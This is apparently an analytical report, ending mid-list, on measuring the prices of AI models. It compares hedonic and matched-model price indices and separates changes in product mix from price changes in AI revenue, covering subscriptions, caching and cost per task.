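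Suppose that in January one model sells for $1 per million tokens and another, one unit more capable, sells for $2. By July two new models have replaced them at the same prices, each one unit more capable than its predecessor. All four were on sale together for a while in the spring, and no seller changed a price, so a matched-model index shows no change. In the regression, one unit of capability doubles the price, so β is 0.69. The average log price hasn't moved and average θ has risen by one, so the index falls by 0.69 in logs, which means prices have halved. That is correct for a buyer who wanted January's better model, because an equally capable one now costs $1.

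An index that counts every listing equally can understate the fall in what buyers pay for quality, because old models may stay on the price list after people stop buying them. If the January models were still listed in July, the same regression would put β at 0.42 and the fall at only 0.21, or 19 percent, even if nobody was buying them.

### The price and quality of models from January 2025 to July 2026

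Zhu built both kinds of index from the same data. The November 2026 version of the paper has the current results. The data include 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most of the price history comes from archived web pages, whose code contained prices that the visible tables didn't show. Each price is for a mix of three input tokens to one output token, the same mix that Epoch AI used.

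For θ, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, covering 782 models, with a method from educational testing:

logit(s_mk) = a_k (θ_m − d_k) + error

Here s_mk is model m's score on benchmark k as a share of the maximum, and logit(s) is the logarithm of s ÷ (1 − s). The benchmark's difficulty is d_k, and a_k measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixed the scale by setting a = 1 and d = 0 for GPQA Diamond, so a model with a θ of 0 should score about 50 percent on that test and a model with a θ of 1 about 73 percent. No benchmark covers every model, but ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, have enough scores from both before and after July 2024 to link the older models with the newer ones.

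The market's price for capability changes over time, so a single β for the whole period would be wrong. Zhu ran the regression on 13 months of data at a time, kept only the last month's movement, moved the window forward by a month and chained the movements together. The index therefore starts in January 2025, a year after the data do. The regression can use only the 500 or so models that have both a price and a capability estimate.

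From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7 percent. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 percent. In the formula above, the rise in the average log price of the models on sale raised the hedonic index by 0.07 a year, and rising capability lowered it by 0.58 a year. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and β was typically 0.56 per standard deviation.

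A fall of 0.51 in logs means that prices fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That is far slower than the 13-fold annual decline Emberson and Roodman measured, or the 9-fold decline at the bottom of Epoch AI's earlier range. Covering the whole market explains only part of the difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median of capability, much as the threshold method does, and it fell by only 0.46 in logs a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, the lowest price fell by 0.84. Threshold studies often start when a single expensive model reaches a level, but 14 models were already above the median in January 2025. Emberson and Roodman also counted the tokens each answer used, while Zhu's main index is a price per token.

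### Steps when new models arrive

Most of the decline in the hedonic index came in a few months, when cheap, capable models first appeared in the data, sometimes a month after their launch.

| Month | Change in the index (logs) | Change from models already on sale | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | +0.002 | DeepSeek-R1 (34%), o3-mini (13%) |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | −0.001 | GPT-4.1 nano (66%), GPT-4.1 mini (33%) |
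| September 2025 | −0.23 | +0.001 | GPT-5 nano (43%), GPT-5 mini (21%) |

Half of the total fall came in just two months, February and September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to it, because sellers rarely repriced them. A matched-model index follows only those models, so it missed nearly all of the decline.

Between January and December 2025 the index fell by 0.81. From January to July 2026 its movements add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so the data show no fall in 2026. The annual figure of 0.51 averages a year of fast-falling prices with a flat half-year, and it would be a poor guide to prices in 2026 alone. Starting the period one month later, after DeepSeek-R1 arrived, lowers the annual figure to 0.43. Zhu also ran a single regression on the whole sample, from February 2024 to July 2026, which gives a fall of 0.26 a year, with an interval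 from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.14.

The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, reported a hedonic decline of 0.73 a year and a matched-model decline of 0.10, over a period that included August 2026. Zhu has since withdrawn both results. August's prices came from live web pages, while every earlier month's came from archived ones. Only 9 of July's 295 listings appeared under the same label in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings appeared for the first time. But among the 203 models that Zhu could find in both months, the median price change was zero. The index's large fall in August therefore came mostly from the change of source, and Zhu now ends the period in July. The paper discloses that Zhu made this decision after seeing the August result and overruled a rule fixed in advance. Such discretion can bias a study, but the evidence for this change is strong.

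The other result withdrawn from the first version was that buyers' cost per completed task had stagnated even though token prices fell, because reasoning models use more tokens. Zhu now says the data can't settle the question. Three versions of the per-task index give a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all of their intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

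### The effect of suspect benchmarks

Training on a benchmark's questions, known as contamination, would distort the capability scale and therefore the hedonic index built on it. Zhu planned to look for contamination by comparing models released before and after each anchor benchmark came out, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data. A second test checked whether a benchmark seemed easier or harder for models of the same overall capability released in different years. It flagged six of the nine anchors that could be tested, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. This is consistent with contamination, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

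Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the index changed a great deal because it also depends on the distances between models. At the point estimate, which treats each model's capability score as exact, β fell from 1.00 to 0.48. With β at 1.00, buyers pay about 2.7 times as much for a model one standard deviation better, so a new model that offers that improvement at no extra charge counts as a large price cut. With β at 0.48, they pay only 1.6 times as much, and the same new model counts for about half as much in the index.

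Zhu also tried three ways of handling the uncertainty in each capability score. The main estimate, which Zhu chose before running the analysis, draws 20 plausible values of θ for each model. The draws don't take prices into account, which weakens the measured link between capability and price and makes the index fall more slowly. Another method, regression calibration, pulls the least certain scores towards the average for models that entered in the same month.

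| Treatment of uncertainty in θ | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Median β | Annual fall without the six | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main estimate) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.56 | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.82 | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.43 |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 1.00 | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.48 |

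The annual fall therefore runs from 0.34 to 0.89, or from 29 to 59 percent. Excluding the six suspect benchmarks brings the three treatments' widely differing estimates close together. If those benchmarks are contaminated, the best estimate is around 0.35, and two of the three intervals include zero. If they are sound, it is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Zhu can't tell which is true, partly because the list of suspect benchmarks came from the same audit. The main estimate of 0.51 is a reasonable middle value, but largely because two possible errors push it in opposite directions.

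Other checks are reassuring but not very demanding. Zhu's scale has a correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar combined score from Epoch AI, across 504 models. But the price index changed by half between two versions of the scale that had a correlation of 0.998, so a high correlation can't establish that the distances between models are right. The scale is more precise for the best models than for weaker ones, because laboratories and leaderboards test the best models on more benchmarks. That helps in studying OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn much of their revenue from leading models.

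### List prices, usage and subscriptions

Zhu's index measures posted prices, but large customers often pay less. Sellers give discounts on repeated input that they can store, on jobs that can wait, and to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. The prices customers paid fell faster than the index if these discounts grew between 2025 and 2026, and more slowly if they shrank. The public data don't show whether the discounts grew or shrank.

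The index also counts every listing equally, because no public source shows how much buyers spent on each model over the whole period. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price lowered the log price of one listing by 1.61. Averaged over the 295 listings in Zhu's July data, a cut of that size lowers the log price by about 0.005, or about half a percent in price, even if Luna handled a large share of the world's tokens.

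Zhu tested the effect of usage on a small part of the data, the 56 models in 2025 with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models. With every model weighted equally, the group's hedonic price fell by 1.94 a year in logs. Weighting by tokens raised the rate to 3.07, so usage was concentrated where the price of capability was falling fastest. The intervals are wide, and customers of a marketplace built for comparing models probably switch more readily than a bank with a year-long contract. The test suggests that the main index understates the fall for active buyers, but it can't show how large the understatement is for other buyers.

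Zhu's regression excludes subscriptions because a monthly fee doesn't set a price per token. It also excludes image, audio and video models and AI that companies build into other software. Leaving out subscriptions matters more for OpenAI, which relies more on subscribers than Anthropic does.

A hedonic index, which tracks the relationship between prices and quality in the market, may also understate how much buyers gain, for instance when a new model does something that no earlier model could do at any price. Zhu cites a proof by the economist Ariel Pakes that such an index gives an upper bound on the change in the cost of living.

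### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body for mostly rich countries, built a quality-adjusted index of AI prices before Zhu did. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index fell by about 80 percent in two years. It also tracks the models with the best trade-off between price and performance, and finds that cheaper or better models replaced about 30 percent of them every month. Zhu dates the 80 percent fall from March 2023 to January 2025 and converts it to 0.88 a year in logs, just inside the 0.34 to 0.89 range. But the OECD index covers images and audio as well as text, weights them by an assumed pattern of demand, and ends in the month when Zhu's begins.

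The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, gives a newer figure that is easier to compare with Zhu's. Its index for text models alone fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 0.7 a year in logs. Zhu's whole-sample regression, which covers the same kind of model over almost the same months, gives a decline of 0.26 a year, and the fastest rate in its interval is 0.62. The OECD's prices therefore fell more than twice as fast as Zhu's. The headline numbers alone make the two indices look more alike than they are.

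Some of the gap may come from how the OECD builds its figures. According to the OECD's method note, *AIKoD data*, researchers collect list prices from the websites of 51 cloud providers, average them when several providers sell the same model, and combine input and output prices at three to one, as Zhu does. For quality, the OECD takes a weighted average of scores on four kinds of task: high-school questions, graduate-level questions, users' preferences between answers, and novel problems. Zhu's scale instead uses estimates of how difficult each of its 64 benchmarks is. The two scales will space the same models differently, and Zhu's audit showed how much the spacing matters.

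The OECD also adjusts for reasoning models, whose users pay for output tokens they never see. Its formula multiplies the output price by the ratio of visible output tokens to all output tokens, which lowers the price when it should raise it. If a model generates 1,000 tokens and shows 200, the formula cuts the output price to a fifth, but the customer has paid five times the posted price for each visible token. The OECD may have inverted the ratio only in its note and calculated the index correctly. If it did apply the formula as written, reasoning models would look much cheaper than they are, and the index would have fallen too fast after they arrived in late 2024.

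The brief warns that cheaper tokens may not make work cheaper, because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. But the brief gives no index of the price per task, so the OECD's figures have the same gap as Zhu's.

### Earlier cases in chips, cloud computing, clothing and televisions

Bajari and colleagues trace hedonic price models to work by Court in 1939 and Griliches in 1961. Later studies of computers, which described quality with features such as processor speed and memory, set the pattern for information technology. Microprocessors are the closest match to AI. A 2018 study by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, which Zhu summarises, measured the quality of chips with performance benchmarks. It found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already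 on sale, because the index missed the improvement in new chips sold at similar prices. AI developers price their models in a similar way. One difference is that anyone can run a speed test on a chip, while AI benchmarks may leak into the data that developers use for training.

Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers by the hour, is a service like AI. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built hedonic indices for Amazon's computing and database services but used a matched-model index for its storage. Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations for a regression, so they divided Amazon's prices by the company's own unit of computing performance. This is the simplest form of quality adjustment, and it treats a machine with twice the performance as twice as much product. AI sellers share no such unit, and a model that scores twice as high on a benchmark isn't obviously twice as useful.

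Matched-model indices can also overstate the fall in prices. In Amazon's clothing sales from 2013 to 2017, Bajari and colleagues found that the matched index fell by 3.12 percent a year and the hedonic index by only 0.98 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used hedonic regressions for televisions in the US consumer price index since 1999, and a 2021 study found that a strict matched-model index would have fallen 1.38 percentage points a year faster than the published one. The likely reason is that shops mark down clothes and televisions as they age, then bring in replacements at full price, so an index that follows each item records the markdowns but misses the return to full price.

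The direction of the error therefore depends on how sellers price old products. AI developers mostly leave the prices of their old models unchanged, so in AI, as in chips, the matched-model index falls too slowly. If developers began cutting the prices of old models sharply before retiring them, and launched replacements at much higher prices, the index could fall too fast.

### How US agencies price software

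The BLS's published list of methods includes hedonic adjustments for men's suits and underwear but none for men's accessories. For software, the agency uses matched models without hedonic adjustment, according to Zhu, who cites economists connected with the Federal Reserve. If it priced AI subscriptions the same way, a plan that stayed at $20 a month while the model behind it improved greatly would show no price change.

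*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examined software prices in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve uses to judge inflation. Between November 2025 and March 2026, software and accessories added more to inflation than ever before, more than nine standard deviations above the historical average. The note attributed between a quarter and well over half of that contribution to measurement error, as quoted in Livewire Markets' *The tech boom is boosting US inflation*. Part of the error came from flash drives, which the software data included by mistake and which had become more expensive because of AI companies' demand for memory.

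Miran, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, has described a similar confusion between price and quantity in fees for managing investments. If a client pays a fixed 1 percent of her portfolio each year and the portfolio grows by 20 percent, the PCE index counts the higher fee as a 20 percent price rise, though Miran argues that she is buying more of the service. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reports his example.

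These errors have little effect on the consumer price index, because software and accessories made up only 0.027 percent of its weight in December 2024, according to the BLS. Most AI sold by the token goes to businesses, so it belongs in the producer price index, which tracks what sellers receive. In 2023, Sawyer and O'Bryan of the BLS tested hedonic regressions for cloud computing in that index, measuring quality by the providers' own benchmarks or by the features of their processors. They presented the work as an exploration that the agency might adopt later.

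In Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson argue that statistical agencies often value a company's own AI by what it cost to build, then adjust that figure with a general price index for software. If better tools double what a model can do at the same cost, the official figures show no increase in output. They suggest that the BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, try experimental price indices that adjust software for quality using AI benchmark scores, reliability measures and users' ratings. The main risk is that the results depend on which benchmarks are chosen. In Zhu's audit, dropping six benchmarks lowered the point estimate of the annual fall in prices from 0.89 to 0.38, so an agency would have to publish its choice of benchmarks and the range of results that other choices give.

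Makridis and Brynjolfsson also propose measuring the quantity of AI directly, in a common unit they call Normalized Token Equivalents. Providers already count the tokens they process, and the government could convert those counts into this unit. This method would not need list prices and would include subscriptions. But a token from Luna and a token from Sol are not the same amount of service, so statisticians would again need a measure of quality to decide how many Luna tokens equal one from Sol.

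Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, also estimate quantity directly, from data centre capacity, chip efficiency and progress in algorithms. They conclude that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by more than 2,500 percent in 2024 and again in 2025, or more than 26-fold a year. Because they multiply the three factors, any error in the estimate of algorithmic progress carries through to that figure.

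## Separate changes in what customers buy from changes in price

A price index tracks what models cost. A seller's revenue also depends on which models customers choose, and AI customers change their choices often. Average revenue per token, which is revenue divided by the number of tokens sold, mixes the two effects. Analysts can sometimes estimate this average when a company discloses nothing about individual products, but it is not a price. It can hold steady while every price halves if customers switch to more expensive models.

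### The shift-share calculation

Average revenue per token is a weighted average of prices, Σ s_i × p_i, where p_i is the price of model i and s_i is its share of the tokens sold. Economists split a change in such an average with a shift-share calculation:

change in average = Σ s_i × Δp_i + Σ p_i × Δs_i + Σ Δs_i × Δp_i

Here s_i and p_i are the starting values and Δ means the change since then. The first sum is the price effect, the change that would have happened if customers had kept buying the same mix. The second is the mix effect, the change that would have happened if prices had not changed. The third is the interaction between the two effects.

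Suppose a seller charges $1 per million tokens for a small model and $10 for its flagship. Both prices halve, total token use triples, and the flagship's share of tokens rises from 20 to 50 percent.

| | Price before | Tokens before | Revenue before | Price after | Tokens after | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $1.00 | 80M | $80 | $0.50 | 150M | $75 |
| Flagship | $10.00 | 20M | $200 | $5.00 | 150M | $750 |
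| Total | $2.80 (average) | 100M | $280 | $2.75 (average) | 300M | $825 |

The average has barely moved, and revenue has nearly tripled although every price halved. The calculation separates the causes:

- Price effect: 0.8 × (−$0.50) + 0.2 × (−$5) = −$1.40
- Mix effect: $1 × (−0.3) + $10 × 0.3 = +$2.70
- Interaction: (−0.3) × (−$0.50) + 0.3 × (−$5) = −$1.35

The price effect, the mix effect and their interaction add up to −$0.05. The interaction is large because customers moved to the flagship while its price was falling, and it can't be attributed to price or mix alone. A common solution is to split it equally between them, which makes the price effect about −$2.08 and the mix effect about +$2.03.

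For work on revenue, a version that multiplies is easier to use:

revenue growth = token growth × price change × mix change

In the example, that is 2.95 = 3 × 0.50 × 1.96. The mix change of 1.96 is the new average of $2.75 divided by $1.40, which is what the average would have been at the new prices if the shares had stayed the same.

Dividing revenue growth by the change in average revenue per token gives 3, which is only the growth in the token count. Dividing it by the price index of 0.50 gives 5.9, because that method counts one flagship token as ten small-model tokens. The second figure is right if flagship tokens are worth ten times as much to buyers, but too high if many customers switched only because the seller made the flagship the default in its software.

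The formula also needs a starting price for every model, but a new model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) doesn't have one. A hedonic regression can estimate it. Without that estimate, the mix term includes the whole effect of the launch, even any part that was really a fall in price for a given quality.

### Newer models at higher list prices

OpenAI's list price for its flagship model has risen more than fourfold since August 2025. The table's combined price assumes three input tokens for every output token, the same mix as Zhu's index. The GPT-5 price comes from *OpenAI API Pricing* on the price-tracking site ModelPricing, and the GPT-5.2 price comes from TestingCatalog (2025). OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its *Flagship models* lists the two Astra models. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the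 launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date | OpenAI flagship | Input / output per million tokens | Combined price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $3.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | $4.81 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $5.63 |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $11.25 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $11.25 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
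| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16.00 |

A customer who always bought the flagship and never changed how many tokens she used would have paid OpenAI 4.7 times as much in November 2026 as in August 2025. Each flagship was better than the last, so she would not have been paying 4.7 times as much for the same product. The meaning of "flagship" also shifted. GPT-6.2 Sol, one step below Astra, costs $2 and $10, for a combined price of $4, which is only 16 percent above GPT-5. OpenAI had already added a more expensive model to the GPT-5 line in December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21 and $168.

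Anthropic's prices moved the other way. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, the leading model, Claude Opus 4, cost $15 and $75. By autumn 2026 the same page listed Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and a new, more expensive model, Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50. Fable 5.2 launched on November 9 at $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A customer who stayed with the Opus line therefore pays 73 percent less per token than in 2025, and one who moved up to Fable 5.2 pays 47 percent less. Prices for the mid-range Sonnet models fell by a third. Only the smallest models became more expensive, with a 25 percent increase from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5.

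Customers who always bought each company's best model raised OpenAI's revenue per token and lowered Anthropic's. By November the two companies' leading models cost the same.

Even these comparisons assume that a token is a fixed amount of text. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into roughly 30 percent more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Sonnet's price fell from $3 to $2 per million input tokens, which is a third less per token but only about 13 percent less per page of text. If customers switched to the newer models and processed the same text, the number of tokens sold would rise by about 30 percent.

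In May 2026, investor Tomasz Tunguz noted in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that OpenAI's flagship prices had fallen and then started to rise again, while Google was raising prices on all its models. He saw this as a change of strategy, in which companies cut prices when cash is plentiful and they want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. Since then, prices have often fallen. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks. This could be a new fight for market share, consistent with Tunguz's theory, or a result of cheaper computing, and list prices aren't enough to tell the two apart.

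Price cuts have been much deeper for small models than for flagships. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), while Astra stayed at $10 and $50. Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, a combined $0.20, so Astra's tokens cost 100 times as much. In July the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models cost only five times as much as the cheapest. A wider gap means that a small shift in which models customers use has a larger effect on the average price. If customers who used only Luna moved 1 percent of their tokens to Astra, their average price would rise from $0.20 to about $0.40.

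Customers switch to cheaper models as well as to more expensive ones. According to Xataka, Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on many tasks, and its tokens cost 60 percent less. If that claim is right, a company that switched from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 for those tasks and used the same number of tokens would pay Anthropic 60 percent less for them and lose little or no capability.

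### Several prices for one model

The same model can also have several prices at once, depending on how quickly the customer needs an answer. Requests that can wait cost half the standard rate when sent as a batch, and OpenAI's Fast mode costs twice the standard rate, according to CloudZero (2026). A newer Ultrafast setting costs three times the standard rate for the GPT-6.2 models and will cost six times from March 2027. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra therefore cost from $20 to $120, though the model's capability is the same. When revenue per token grows because customers choose faster service, the growth reflects demand for speed.

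Stored input matters even more. When software repeatedly sends a model the same long document or conversation, the seller can keep a processed copy, called a cache, and charge much less to reread it. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. Agents reread their own history at every step of a long task, so cached tokens can make up most of what they use.

Leaving out the small charge for storing the cache, an Opus 5.5 customer pays an average of $8 per million tokens for a chatbot that reads three new tokens for each token it writes. An agent whose tokens are 95 percent cached input, 3 percent new input and 2 percent output averages $0.71 per million. If the customer replaces the chatbot with the agent, average revenue per token falls 11-fold with no change in price or model. Zhu's and the OECD's price indices assume a fixed mix of tokens, so they don't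 capture this shift. They also miss cuts to the cached rate. In November OpenAI lowered the price of Astra's cached input by 60 percent and its other token prices by only 20 percent, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

### Tokens per task

According to CloudZero, when GPT-6 Astra launched at twice the previous flagship's list price, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should compare the price of a completed task. He had an obvious interest in that comparison. Reasoning models and agents also use many more tokens, and researchers disagree about whether the cost of a task is rising as a result.

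In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* and argued that they probably are. He used a measure from the research group METR called the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of running a model on a task at its horizon by the length of that task, which gives an hourly cost to compare with a software engineer's. He couldn't use METR's total spending on its tests, because METR keeps running a model long after its results have stopped improving. He instead took the cost from a METR chart that plots the length of task each model can do against the money spent on it.

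On that chart each model's curve rises steeply and then flattens. Ord marked a "sweet spot," where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, beyond which a 10 percent rise in spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1 percent. At the sweet spot, costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose quickly beyond it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points.

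AI revenue could rise without a new model if customers moved to longer tasks. With GPT-5, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a customer who switches to the longer task pays about 24 times as much for less than three times the work.

Ord called his findings moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but the evidence may be weaker than that. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so the trend over time is inferred from differences between models. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, covers more models and shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, but horizon still correlates with token use.

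Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, replied to a related argument by Ord. Ord had written that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, helps mostly by teaching models to make use of longer answers. He concluded that each gain adds a running cost, which sellers can't spread over many users the way they can spread the cost of training. Denain agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, but he objected that Ord looked only at the best models at the time of their release. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly afterwards, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

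His example comes from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In April 2025 o4-mini, on its high reasoning setting, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December GPT-5.2, on its low setting, needed about 5 million to do the same. It used about a ninth as many tokens, but each was about three times as expensive, so the same work became three times cheaper. An analyst who followed only the token price would have recorded a large price rise, and one who followed only the token count would have recorded a collapse in use.

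Besides better chips and software, Denain credited more concise reasoning and distillation, which trains small models to imitate the answers of larger ones. He also said the trend might slow, because a model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent, and might be partly an illusion, because distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that frontier models working at their 50 percent time horizon cost about 3 percent of what human labour would cost for the same task, and that this share has not risen over time. This directly contradicts Ord's hourly result, and it concerns change over time, which Ord had not plotted. It is compatible with Denain's point, because the cost of a one-hour task can fall every year while models move on to ten-hour tasks at the same 3 percent. Longer tasks need more tokens, just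 as longer jobs need more wages, so higher spending per task isn't evidence of worse value.

The effect on revenue depends on which of these trends customers follow. A customer's spending is the hours of human work she delegates to AI multiplied by the price of having AI do an hour's worth of that work.

- If Ord is right, the cost of an hour's worth rises at the frontier. Revenue from customers who keep moving to the hardest tasks then grows faster than the work they get done, and it overstates gains in capability.
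- If customers instead keep giving models the same tasks, Denain's rate applies. They must delegate five to ten times as many each year for their spending to stay level, so flat revenue would hide a large rise in use.
- If Redwood's flat 3 percent holds, revenue from customers at the frontier grows in step with the work. At Ord's $120 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and a ten-hour task $36. Here a tenfold rise in spending per task reflects a tenfold rise in what models can do.

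Redwood's figure is for single attempts at tasks that models fail half the time. A customer who throws away failures and tries again would pay around 6 percent for each success, plus the cost of checking, which could easily be larger. The saving is still large enough that price seems unlikely to keep many customers from using models for this kind of work. Being unable to trust the results seems more likely to stop them.

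The most recent launches support Denain's side of the exchange, at least from one model to the next. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $4.00 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 36 percent less than the first Astra's $6.24, according to Mynavi News. A 20 percent cut in the main token prices accounts for half of that fall in log points, and fewer tokens and cheaper cached input account for the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per task at less than a third of the first Astra's. The price of cached input fell by 60 percent, which would not explain that drop even if the whole bill were for cached input, so the new model almost certainly used fewer tokens as well.

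A customer who wanted only the first Astra's level of performance could save much more. Ten or eleven weeks after Astra's launch, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score of 57 on the index at $1.01 per task, about a sixth of Astra's cost. These are benchmark costs, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models were getting more expensive to run on benchmarks. Customers may also respond to cheaper tasks by setting harder ones.

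### Subscriptions

A subscriber's price per token depends more on her usage limits and habits than on any price list. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 40 million tokens pays $0.50 per million, while someone who uses 1 million tokens on the same plan pays $20 per million. Together they average $0.98 per million. If a second person who uses 1 million tokens signs up, the average rises to $1.43, even though fees, limits and models haven't changed. A company that adds casual subscribers faster than heavy ones will appear to be raising its prices.

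List prices are a poor guide to these effective prices. When OpenAI cut its token prices, it did not change the usage included in its plans or their five-hour and weekly limits, so a subscriber who regularly reaches her limit got no extra tokens. Dividing her fee by an index of list prices would show growth in service that she did not receive.

When customers switch to a better model, revenue rises if they pay by the token but stays the same if their subscription already includes that model. ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge, under a cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs (2026). By late September, Astra's list price was five times that of GPT-6 Sol. A subscriber who moved ten questions from Sol to Astra used tokens worth at least five times as much at list prices but paid OpenAI nothing more. A business paying by the token would have paid the full increase.

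Efficiency gains also reach subscribers without any change in price. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models can do more work within existing limits. Mynavi News reports that the new Astra used 22 percent fewer output tokens than the old one on GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of professional work. If the limits count output tokens, a subscriber can fit about 28 percent more of these tasks into the same allowance. Xataka notes, however, that some users have the impression that the credits in their paid plans run out sooner with each new generation. Both can be true, because a subscriber who always chooses the newest flagship uses her allowance on more expensive tokens and probably asks more of the model.

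Subscription revenue needs its own deflator, ideally the average fee divided by the quality-adjusted work that subscribers get from their plans. Outsiders can rarely observe that work. A workable substitute is to track the fee and the number of subscribers separately, and to treat growth in subscribers as growth in customers without assuming anything about how much each one uses.

### Advertising and open-weight models

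OpenAI also has a product for advertisers, and the menu on its *Pricing* page links to tools for publishing and measuring ads in ChatGPT. Ads bring in revenue from people who may pay nothing themselves. Suppose a free user uses 1 million tokens a month, and OpenAI starts earning $1 a month from showing her ads. Revenue per million tokens rises from zero to $1, although she is asking the same model the same questions. Ad revenue depends on how long people spend in ChatGPT and how much advertisers will pay to reach them. An analyst who wants to learn about capability should leave it out, because a token price index doesn't apply to it.

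Open-weight models create the reverse problem because they supply capability but earn their developers little. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on a closed model at $10 per million tokens, then moves the work to an equally good open model that a hosting company sells at $1 per million. It still uses 100 million tokens a month, but its spending falls 90 percent with no loss of capability. The closed model's developer loses $1,000 in monthly revenue, the host gains $100, and the open model's developer may receive nothing. If the company runs the model on its own computers, even the $100 drops out of AI revenue, and the company pays for hardware and electricity instead.

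Such departures also distort the original seller's figures. In the shift-share example, suppose that all the customers of the $1 small model leave for an open one before any price changes. The seller keeps only its flagship customers, so its revenue falls from $280 to $200 while its average revenue per token rises from $2.80 to $10. An analyst who treated that average as a price would conclude that the seller had more than tripled its prices.

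### Checks that reveal a shift in mix

Analysts can look for a shift in mix in several ways, even with limited data.

1. Compare the change in average revenue per token with a matched-model index for the same period. Suppose a company's revenue triples while its reported token count rises tenfold. Average revenue per token has fallen 70 percent. If the list prices of its existing models fell by only 7 percent, mix and discounts must explain the rest, a factor of about 0.32.
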